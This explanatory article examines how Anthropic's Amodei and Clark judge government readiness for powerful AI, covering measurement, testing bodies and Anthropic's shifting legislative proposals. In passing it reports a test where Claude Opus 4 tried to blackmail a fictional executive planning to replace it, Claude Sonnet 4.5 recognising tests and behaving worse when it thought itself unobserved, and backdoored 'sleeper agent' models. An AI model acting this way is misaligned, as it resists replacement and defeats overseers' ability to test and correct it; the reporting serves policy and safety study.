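# Anthropic's leaders on government readiness for powerful AI

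## What do Anthropic's leaders say governments are unprepared for?

Anthropic is an American AI company that builds the Claude models and sells access to them to businesses, consumers and governments. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was a biologist before moving into AI in 2014. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he began working on the risks of AI in 2016. He ran research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Jack Clark, also a co-founder, was a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director. He has led Anthropic's policy work and writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research.

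Both men argue that AI is advancing faster than governments can understand or regulate it. Amodei gives his reasons in more detail, mostly in long essays published in 2026. He says that legislatures act too slowly, that regulators know too little about what they would regulate, and that AI will soon bring more power than any government or company should hold unchecked.

Most of the rules at issue would cover only frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Laws usually define these models by how much computing power or money went into training them. A legislature can set such a threshold in advance even though nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do.

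In the United States, both Congress and state legislatures can make rules of this kind. A state's law can bind companies that do business there even if they are based elsewhere, so a large state such as California can in practice set terms for the whole industry. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Congress can remove state rules without replacing them, so the outcome of a fight over preemption can determine whether any rule exists.

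Anthropic has a financial stake in all of this. Rules with high fixed costs burden the biggest firms least, limits on chip sales to China hold back Chinese rivals, and warnings that AI is immensely powerful also advertise it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The company was preparing to go public, had just finished its second profitable quarter in a row, and was talking of a potential market of $30 trillion.

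In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by an industry for its own benefit. He also says, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure is the company's own, and the decision fits its case for export controls. Anthropic's commercial stake does not make Amodei's diagnosis wrong, but it is a good reason to want outside evidence wherever he relies on what he sees from inside the industry.

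### Powerful AI and when it might arrive

Amodei's argument is about what he calls powerful AI. In the definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including browsing the internet, ordering materials and directing other people. Without supervision, it can complete tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body but can operate machines and laboratory equipment remotely. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

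In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had tied the estimate to the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. He thinks powerful AI is likely if those laws hold for "only a year or two longer," which puts its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September he added that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed the change mainly to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round.

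More than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws, so they are a reasonable basis for expecting further improvement. They are a weaker basis for predicting a date, because they describe how performance improves with scale but not what level of performance would count as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". The last step of the estimate is therefore Amodei's judgement. There may also be no single arrival date, since models could meet some of the conditions well before others.

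If powerful AI were fifteen years away, Congress would have time to legislate at its usual pace and the complaint about speed would be much weaker, but the worries about information and power would remain.

### Speed

Amodei's June essay compares Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits have to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei writes that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses. He grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because they hold grave powers and should seldom use them in haste.

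The trouble goes beyond a slow process meeting a fast one. Exponential growth looks unimpressive for most of its course, so the evidence that would move a legislature turns up late. A few years ago, Amodei recalls, policymakers who looked at what AI could then do saw something like a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency, and few saw a reason to intervene. Suppose a capability doubles every year and a bill takes three years to become law. The law will then apply to something eight times as capable as what its drafters had in front of them. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

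He says minds were changed by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026 that showed how serious a risk frontier models pose to computer security. Even so, he judged in June that the policies then taking shape were at least a year behind the technology.

Some of his supporting evidence is slightly oversimplified. He says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His description of recent models is fair, but he understates what the earlier ones could do. GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant that could complete whole functions for programmers, was on general sale in June 2022. Models have still improved enormously since then.

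The comparison to Treebeard also fits Congress better than American government as a whole. Amodei himself says that California and New York passed transparency laws for frontier developers, and that Illinois did the same in early 2026. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, but don't dictate what the procedures must contain. They are modest, but Congress had passed nothing comparable by then.

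He complains that governments regulate too little, but in medicine he fears that regulation will hold back progress. In both cases, he faults governments for being unable to change pace. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, partly because the system assumes that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. If AI multiplies the number of good candidates, he expects a backlog. He wants the agencies to start writing standards now for accepting AI methods in place of some experiments, such as toxicology tests on several animal species, so that they can adopt the methods as soon as they work.

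*The Adolescence of Technology* is about the possibility that governments could act faster and still act unwisely. Its title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei finds it "deeply unclear whether our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to handle what is coming. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as anyone else, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He says a competent security official would call that perhaps the gravest threat in a century. Yet he complains that many American policymakers seem to see nothing to worry about, and that some deny AI carries any risks.

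By June he had grown more hopeful. He found policymakers unusually open to acting, and compared them to Treebeard and his forest waking up. So the doubt about maturity is partly about whether policymakers are paying attention, which can change within months.

### Information

Amodei uses two older ideas to explain why acting early is difficult even for a government that wants to. The first, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the knowledge to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, because the people doing the work have that knowledge. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Society can easily steer a young technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy, and steering it is slow and expensive.

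Amodei thinks AI in 2023 and 2024 fit the first half of that dilemma. Anthropic believed that future models might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act destructively on their own, but it did not know what form the danger would take, how best to test for it or which safeguards would work. A detailed law written then could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it tests and safeguards its models. With a fixed list of requirements, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort (more a figure of speech than a measurement), while some of the largest risks are left off the list. A statute, though, is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

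Developers know more than regulators do, but still not enough. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested during some pre-release safety tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it believed it was unobserved, its behaviour got worse. Amodei concludes that testing before release is much less certain than it looks. Governments that receive developers' test results face the same uncertainty, which is one reason for them to measure AI themselves, as Clark has long urged. On jobs, governments have the advantage because they hold economic data that no AI company has, although Anthropic can see how people use Claude.

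By June 2026 Amodei thought the period of ignorance about the most serious risks had ended, and he proposed mandatory testing of the most capable models. This approach depends on governments being able to act after a danger becomes clear but before it becomes unmanageable. His argument about speed implies that they will have little time to do so. The faster AI advances, the stronger the case for legislating before the evidence is in, but laws written that early are more likely to target the wrong thing.

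### Power

The remaining worry is that AI could remove practical limits on government power, and it would apply even to a government that was quick and well informed. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but a fully automated drone army might remove that check. Surveillance has had a similar limit, since someone had to listen to the recordings and read the files. American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a profile of every citizen. Amodei thinks existing constitutional protections were not written with this in mind. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop the government from buying such data for bulk analysis, and have courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons. He also suggests that anyone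 facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's own.

Amodei includes AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power. His January essay ranks them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacentres. He admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" to say this as the head of an AI company. In June he cited the East India Company, a business that took on the functions of a state, and wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. His main check on companies is regulation, but he also points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic designed the Trust itself, so it is weaker evidence of accountability than an external check.

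Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has gone to court. In February 2026 Amodei refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut Claude out of military contracts. A federal judge in California found in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one in a parallel case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed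 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The appeals court's majority held that balancing the competing risks is a job for the President and the Secretary of War. That is a defensible view of who should decide about weapons, but it leaves a company's contract terms as a weak check on the state. It also adds to a problem with Amodei's own testing proposal, which would let the government block the release of a dangerous model and so give officials new power over companies they may dislike. He asks for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and how well the proposal would guard against abuse depends largely on how strong those protections are.

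### Are lawmakers too slow or too hasty?

Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Frazier (2026) praises much of Amodei's January essay but complains that American policymakers are rushing to regulate AI with little or no evidence. His example is a set of proposals in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion services remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using such a tool. Nobody knows whether the reminders would help, and users might learn to ignore the notices that matter. He adds that many state laws provide too little for collecting data on their effects and have no sunset clause, which would make them lapse on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. He also faults Amodei for increasingly blurring the line between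 powerful AI and what Frazier calls "Boring AI" over the course of the essay, because fear of powerful AI can then be used to justify rules for Boring AI.

If this is right, speeding up legislatures could make matters worse. Amodei's position addresses much of this concern. The January essay asks for the lightest rules that will do the job. The June proposal, which doesn't include hourly chatbot reminders, covers only models above a threshold of computing power and only four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

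Frazier wants intervention only for proven risks at the frontier. The June case meets that standard best on cyberattacks, where the evidence was strong. Amodei wrote only that biology risks "may soon follow" and that risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind.

Frazier's other point is harder to rebut. He argues that costly or vague safety rules favour established companies, and so could worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears. Amodei responds that the California and New York laws spare small developers, with provisions that apply from $500 million in annual revenue, but Frazier reports that startups dispute how much this helps them. A threshold based on computing power has a similar limit, because it protects small firms that build modest models but not those that hope to train a frontier model and compete with Anthropic.

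## Why does Jack Clark want governments to measure AI?

Frazier and Amodei disagree about how fast lawmakers should move, but both complain that lawmakers act on too little knowledge. Clark has worked on that problem for years. On his website, he describes making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people as the greatest challenge of the century. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, Clark and his colleagues there suggested that governments monitor AI's abilities and effects. He developed the idea in Anthropic's first year with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge.

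Whittlestone and Clark (2021) point out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments track inflation to manage the economy and count traffic to plan roads, but have no regular figures on AI. Governments convene experts instead, which is slow and only works once somebody has noticed an issue to ask about. Facial recognition and deepfakes surprised governments even though the techniques had been in development for well over a decade, much of it in public.

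### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. A measurement reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a speech recognition system handles regional accents. Monitoring means repeating a measurement to detect changes. For example, a government that tracked research on both cyberattack and cyberdefence could notice if attack research was advancing faster and fund cyberdefence in response.

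Governments would measure how well AI already in use works, whether it works equally well for everyone, and what harm it does. They would also look at what is coming, which they can estimate from published papers, from scores on benchmarks (standard tests that researchers use to compare systems), and from the money, data and computing power going into research. Because of the scaling laws, a government that knew who was using a great deal of computing power would know where to expect the next highly capable systems.

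Governments would set the aims and keep the core datasets and tools, while paying universities or companies to do some of the work. The authors want this partly so that public employees learn the technology and can advise other departments. They also fear that companies would otherwise write the standards and "mark their own work".

A new measurement body could easily produce reports that nobody in government needs. To avoid that, Whittlestone and Clark would start with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question and to officials who want the answer. They suggest checking which people AI datasets leave out, running competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems, keeping a national record of harms, and tracking which tasks in the economy AI takes over. Amazon ran a yearly contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017, then dropped it because, as Whittlestone and Clark understand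 it, progress had disappointed the company. A government would have had reason to continue the contest, since knowing that robotics is progressing slowly helps with planning for jobs.

### From test photographs to a policy decision

Facial recognition is the paper's most developed example. A tester runs each company's software on face photographs labeled by gender and skin type, then compares its error rates across groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in their Gender Shades project, building on data and methods from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They found that commercial systems performed unevenly, and IBM updated its software in response. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems in 2019, found significant disparities, and published about 1,200 pages of further technical analysis.

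Both of these were occasional audits. Whittlestone and Clark want continuous ones, because vendors keep changing their software and a system that passes one audit may fail a later one. If a legislature had limited the gap in error rates between groups, a regulator could check each new result against that limit. Without such a law, the government could still publish a ranking, much as the Energy Star programme does for appliances, or pay for datasets that include people underrepresented in existing ones.

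The policy decision at the end of this chain is hypothetical. The documented response came from a company, IBM, and no test can settle how large a gap the law should allow. Facial recognition is also unusually easy to measure, because a match is either right or wrong, anyone can buy the product, and the software cannot detect that it is being tested. Frontier models are harder to measure in all three respects.

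### From public papers to company data

The 2021 paper states in a footnote that officials would look only at what an ordinary customer could see and would not seek developers' internal information. In *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) still based his proposal on the technical literature. He argued that most governments were losing their grasp of AI just as its use was spreading. AI researchers already used benchmarks to regulate themselves informally, he wrote, and governments could build systems to follow the same publications. But he also warned that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant faster and faster.

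By 2026 that had become a serious problem. Marina Favaro and Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research body, to show how far AI was speeding up AI research. They cite METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete and found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. They add that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating its own development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

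Favaro and Clark report that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They say the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without measuring their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive, but Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. They also report rising success rates for Claude on coding tasks, though another copy of Claude graded the results.

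These figures are useful, and Favaro and Clark are frank about their weaknesses. But an official who can see only what a customer sees could not have collected them and cannot check them now. The 2021 paper predicted that if governments did not build their own capacity to measure AI, the private sector would fund bodies to do it for commercial ends. The Anthropic Institute is roughly such a body, though it studies a danger that its parent company is helping to create.

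Clark wants this sort of data to serve as a warning. TechRadar quotes questions from the institute's research agenda about what "telemetry", or automatic recording, would reveal the overall speed of AI research, and whether it could give early warning of recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark saw a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In June he told Axios that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to learn about the subject before they started hearing about it in earnest (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*).

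### What Clark asks of public testing bodies

Clark's requests to Congress centre on a small office within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) asked a House committee that June to fund more testing at CAISI. He wanted the testing to cover national security risks and also stranger behaviour. In one experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it.

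His written answers that September were more specific. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, asked Congress to:

- authorise CAISI permanently in law;
- build a staff with both technical and national security expertise;
- consider giving testers more access to classified computing, so that they could run thorough tests without exposing their methods;
- strengthen CAISI's ability to test all frontier models, above all those from authoritarian countries, with confidential tests before wide release.

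Clark wants the tests kept confidential because developers can prepare for published ones. His evidence is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some public tests suggested that the May 2025 version was approaching the level of the best American models, but Anthropic's private tests put it about six months behind. When testers told it to speed up the training of another AI model, for example, its median gain was 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer.

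The same tests illustrate why a public tester would be better placed than Anthropic. DeepSeek's R1 refused only 4 of 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons. Anthropic expected models to refuse at least half, and two Claude models only just passed, refusing 13 and 12. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, ran the test, set the pass mark and reported the result to a committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The results may well be right, but a public body could choose its own questions and threshold. Clark concedes part of this. He says that Anthropic knows less about national security than the government does, and that the country needs tests which people broadly accept as legitimate.

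In 2025 he did not ask for CAISI to have any power over releases. Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the office test its models before and after release, but the agreement was voluntary and, as Clark told the committee, Anthropic kept "full autonomy" over what to release and when. (The company later came to support mandatory testing.)

Clark also wants better economic data. At a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he notes that the Census Bureau now asks manufacturers in its annual survey how many industrial robots they buy, and he suggests doing something equivalent for AI. Such a survey would be close to the 2021 pilot on jobs, and it would avoid most of the trouble with testing because it needs no access to the models.

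### The testing bodies in late 2026

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it is still the federal body that assesses the safety of new models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The same Associated Press investigation found that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

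Congress has moved towards making the centre permanent, as Clark wanted. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and the bill would authorise the money without providing it.

Access to models still depends on developers' consent. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covered or what happened after a bad result.

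Some of the technical work resembles what Clark asked for. In July, NIST launched a programme that grades models on data it keeps to itself (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, the data company Scale released a test of chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The 2021 paper allowed for such partnerships as long as the government sets the aims.

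Britain initially provided more money than the United States. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, while Congress allowed the American office up to $10 million for 2024. These opening budgets reflect early priorities better than present strength. The British institute is part of a government department. Like the American office, it has tested models by agreement with developers, and neither body began with a legal right to demand a model.

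Whittlestone and Clark worried that a measurement body might be too remote from the people who make decisions. CAISI has nearly the opposite problem, because White House officials may now listen to its staff, but Congress, the states and the public see little of what it finds. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected to relying entirely on "institutional faith" when the stakes of AI are high, and asked for evidence that others can verify.

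### Why measure instead of license?

Clark's preference for measurement comes partly from a forecast that went wrong. In 2019 OpenAI at first released GPT-2 only in part, because its staff feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Looking back in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) found that all of those misuses did occur, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The restrictions could not have held anyway, because by his rough estimate the cost of training such a model fell from $100,000 to $500 in five years. He also suspects that holding GPT-2 back encouraged others to build copies.

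Clark concluded that AI experts can often foresee what will happen but are poor at judging when it will happen and how bad it will be. A law based on such a forecast may stay in force after the forecast proves wrong. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote, meaning that governments seldom give up a power once they have it. He therefore had doubts about licences for AI developers, new agencies that could hold up releases, and a worldwide halt to development. He wanted governments to measure AI because measurement would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly, and would commit them to much less.

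This is a good argument for starting with measurement, but it makes measurement sound more harmless than the 2021 paper did. That paper presents information as a source of government influence over the industry, and a body that tests every frontier model would be an obvious choice to hold the power to block one. Government measurement is also easier to reverse than Clark suggests. A statute may be hard to repeal, but a testing team needs money and staff every year. At the 2025 hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda said that NIST had faced cuts of up to 20% of its workforce and more than $325 million in funding. Clark replied that NIST's work on standards and measurement complemented that of private companies, but he did not directly ask for more money. CAISI's silence since then suggests that governments can quite easily lose the ability to measure AI.

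Clark wrote in 2024 that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected. In 2026, he and Favaro wanted the world to have the option of a verifiable slowdown or pause, which would require better measurement than currently exists.

### Limits of measurement

Voluntary access lets developers limit what the government learns. A company could withdraw, or use its most capable model internally without submitting it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. Without these measures, officials might not know that a dangerous model existed. The recommendations go well beyond the customer-level access that Whittlestone and Clark thought sufficient in 2021.

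A test can mislead even with full access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised tests, which makes its good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence. Anthropic could check how much this mattered by altering the model's internal workings, which an outside tester with only a customer's access could not do.

Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder still to find. Anthropic's researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that seem safe until a specific word or phrase triggers them. Clark told the committee that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for this. In his written statement, he concluded that the public needs to be able to trust developers. The difficulty of testing could equally support giving public testers more staff and deeper access, since their tests should check developers' assurances.

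A measurement does not oblige anyone to act. If CAISI found a serious danger under the 2024 agreement, Anthropic could still release the model. One of Clark's proposals would attach consequences to the results without creating a large new agency. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures struggle to turn legal aims into technical rules, but that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make choices about values. Under their proposal, governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from those regulators. Because the regulators would depend on developers for their income, the government would still need enough of its own expertise to tell whether they were regulating effectively.

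## Which laws has Anthropic asked for, and why did its answer change?

When Clark wrote in 2024 about his doubts over powerful new AI agencies, California's legislature was considering creating one. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before a disaster, but two years later it asked Congress to create such a power.

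### The July 2024 letter

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for testing a model for catastrophic risks and limiting them. Several companies already had such plans voluntarily, but the bill set standards that the plans had to meet. A developer's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. If a plan fell short, the state could sue for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt.

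On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee handling the bill, and offered support only if legislators amended it. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders that a government can impose before any damage occurs. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but AI safety researchers were still working out which practices were best. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic thought officials who had never built a frontier model could easily demand the wrong things. It also worried that an agency with a broad and vague mandate might harm startups and independent developers, depending on the agency's opinions or politics.

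Anthropic proposed that developers publish an SSP but decide its contents themselves. The state could punish a developer for failing to publish or follow its plan, or for lying about it. After a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, courts would consider the quality of the SSP when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor plan contributed to the disaster would share liability, even if somebody else had used the model to cause it. Anthropic argued that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop maker cannot realistically prevent a terrorist from using its laptop to plan one.

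### The same attack under both versions

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a model and tests whether it can help hackers attack power grids. The testers only ask the model questions and never give it the software tools that hackers would, which make it far more dangerous. The developer releases the model in March, and in September criminals use it to shut down a regional grid, causing $800 million in damage.

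Under the original bill, the Frontier Model Division could have advised developers to test models with tools. The state could have sued in March, arguing that the tests gave no reasonable assurance, and the developer might have fixed the problem before September. But officials would have had to notice the gap in the tests, and they might instead have focused on a test that did not matter, as Anthropic feared.

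Under Anthropic's version, the state could not have objected to the weak test in March. It could have acted if the developer had falsely claimed to test with tools, or if officials had learned that a catastrophe was imminent. After the attack, a court would ask whether the poor testing showed a lack of reasonable care. If the testing was careless and contributed to the damage, the developer would have to share the cost with the criminals.

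Anthropic's version gives the developer, who knows the model best, a financial reason to look for such gaps. But that reason is weakest for the most dangerous gaps, because a large enough attack would do more damage than the company could pay for. It is also weak for a developer who does not believe in the danger. Anthropic saw it as an advantage that honest sceptics could decline to guard against such risks "at their own peril", but in this example the grid's customers share the peril and had no say in the decision. Anthropic itself wrote in the same letter that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

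### Amodei's August letter and the veto

In August the committee accepted many of Anthropic's amendments and rejected many others. It removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, though the state's Attorney General could still have asked a court for an order at that stage. Developers would still have had to undergo audits, but they could have ignored the auditors' recommendations. So an auditor might have noticed the weak test in the example, but could not have made the developer improve it.

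In an August 21 letter signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not directly ask Newsom to sign. He thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, which made regulation urgent. Because safety methods were changing quickly, he wanted rules that could adapt. He thought prescriptive rules, which tell developers what to do, could make more sense in perhaps two to three years. He wrote that the federal government was in theory better placed to handle such risks, but he was concerned that Congress would not act in time.

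Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Anthropic's amendments would not have met this objection, because they kept the same kind of threshold. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, a view closer to the original bill than to Anthropic's alternative.

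### The moratorium and the transparency laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Amodei opposed this moratorium that June in *The New York Times*. In the passages quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he accepted the aim of avoiding inconsistent state laws that might burden companies and help China. But he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that he thought could fundamentally change the world within two years. He argued that states would be unable to act and that there would be no national policy in their place.

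In 2025, Amodei proposed a federal transparency rule instead. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and disclose how they planned to reduce the risks they found. The rule would not give the government power to stop a release, but Congress could use the information to decide whether to do more. He suggested that states pass similarly narrow laws, which the federal standard could later supersede.

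The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 after Republican senator Marsha Blackburn forced a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A second attempt at preemption also failed that year. Amodei's article may have helped, but the wide margin suggests the moratorium was likely to fail without it.

California then enacted SB 53, also by Wiener, with Anthropic's support. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and tell the truth about both, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These requirements are close to the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal. SB 53 omits the third part, which would have tied liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the developer's plan. Amodei had told Newsom that without an incentive like this, companies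 could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. By that standard, the law Anthropic supported in 2025 did less than Amodei had called essential a year earlier.

Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation, but SB 315 is the only one that also requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June 2026, the law firm still expected the governor to sign the Illinois bill.

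### The June 2026 proposal

By then Anthropic had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that developers test their models for the four risks in Amodei's June essay, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator and give it access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's assessment.

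A government agency could then act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the findings showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

| | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic in July 2024 | Anthropic in June 2026 |
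|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, though the state could raise it | 10²⁵ operations, for developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Safety plan | Must meet state standards | Developer decides the contents | Must cover four risks; developer chooses the methods |
| Government body | New Frontier Model Division | No new agency | An agency that reviews reports and evaluations |
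| Action before harm | Penalties for inadequate plans | Only for missing or unfollowed plans, lies and imminent catastrophe | Fines, bans on release and limits on use |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and subcontractors | Direct employees | Employees and contractors |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |

In the power-grid example, an evaluator could have tested the model with tools and published the result. If the result had shown a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could have stepped in before September.

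The proposal is less strict than the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, to which Amodei compares it. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it, but Anthropic's framework does not make a developer wait for the evaluator's review before releasing a model. The framework also presents the blocking power as one of several "possible approaches" and suggests that governments could start with something lighter.

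To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court for any remedy and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of a risk. These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But the second could leave the agency unable to stop a model if government testers found a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

Anthropic also set much tougher terms for preemption than it had in 2025. It now opposes any override of state law unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, it wants the override to cover only the specific functions the federal law takes on, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and to leave states free to regulate everything else. Obeying the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

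### Had the evidence changed?

Amodei explains the shift by saying that in 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, whereas "now the risks are clearly here." His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which he and Anthropic say found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

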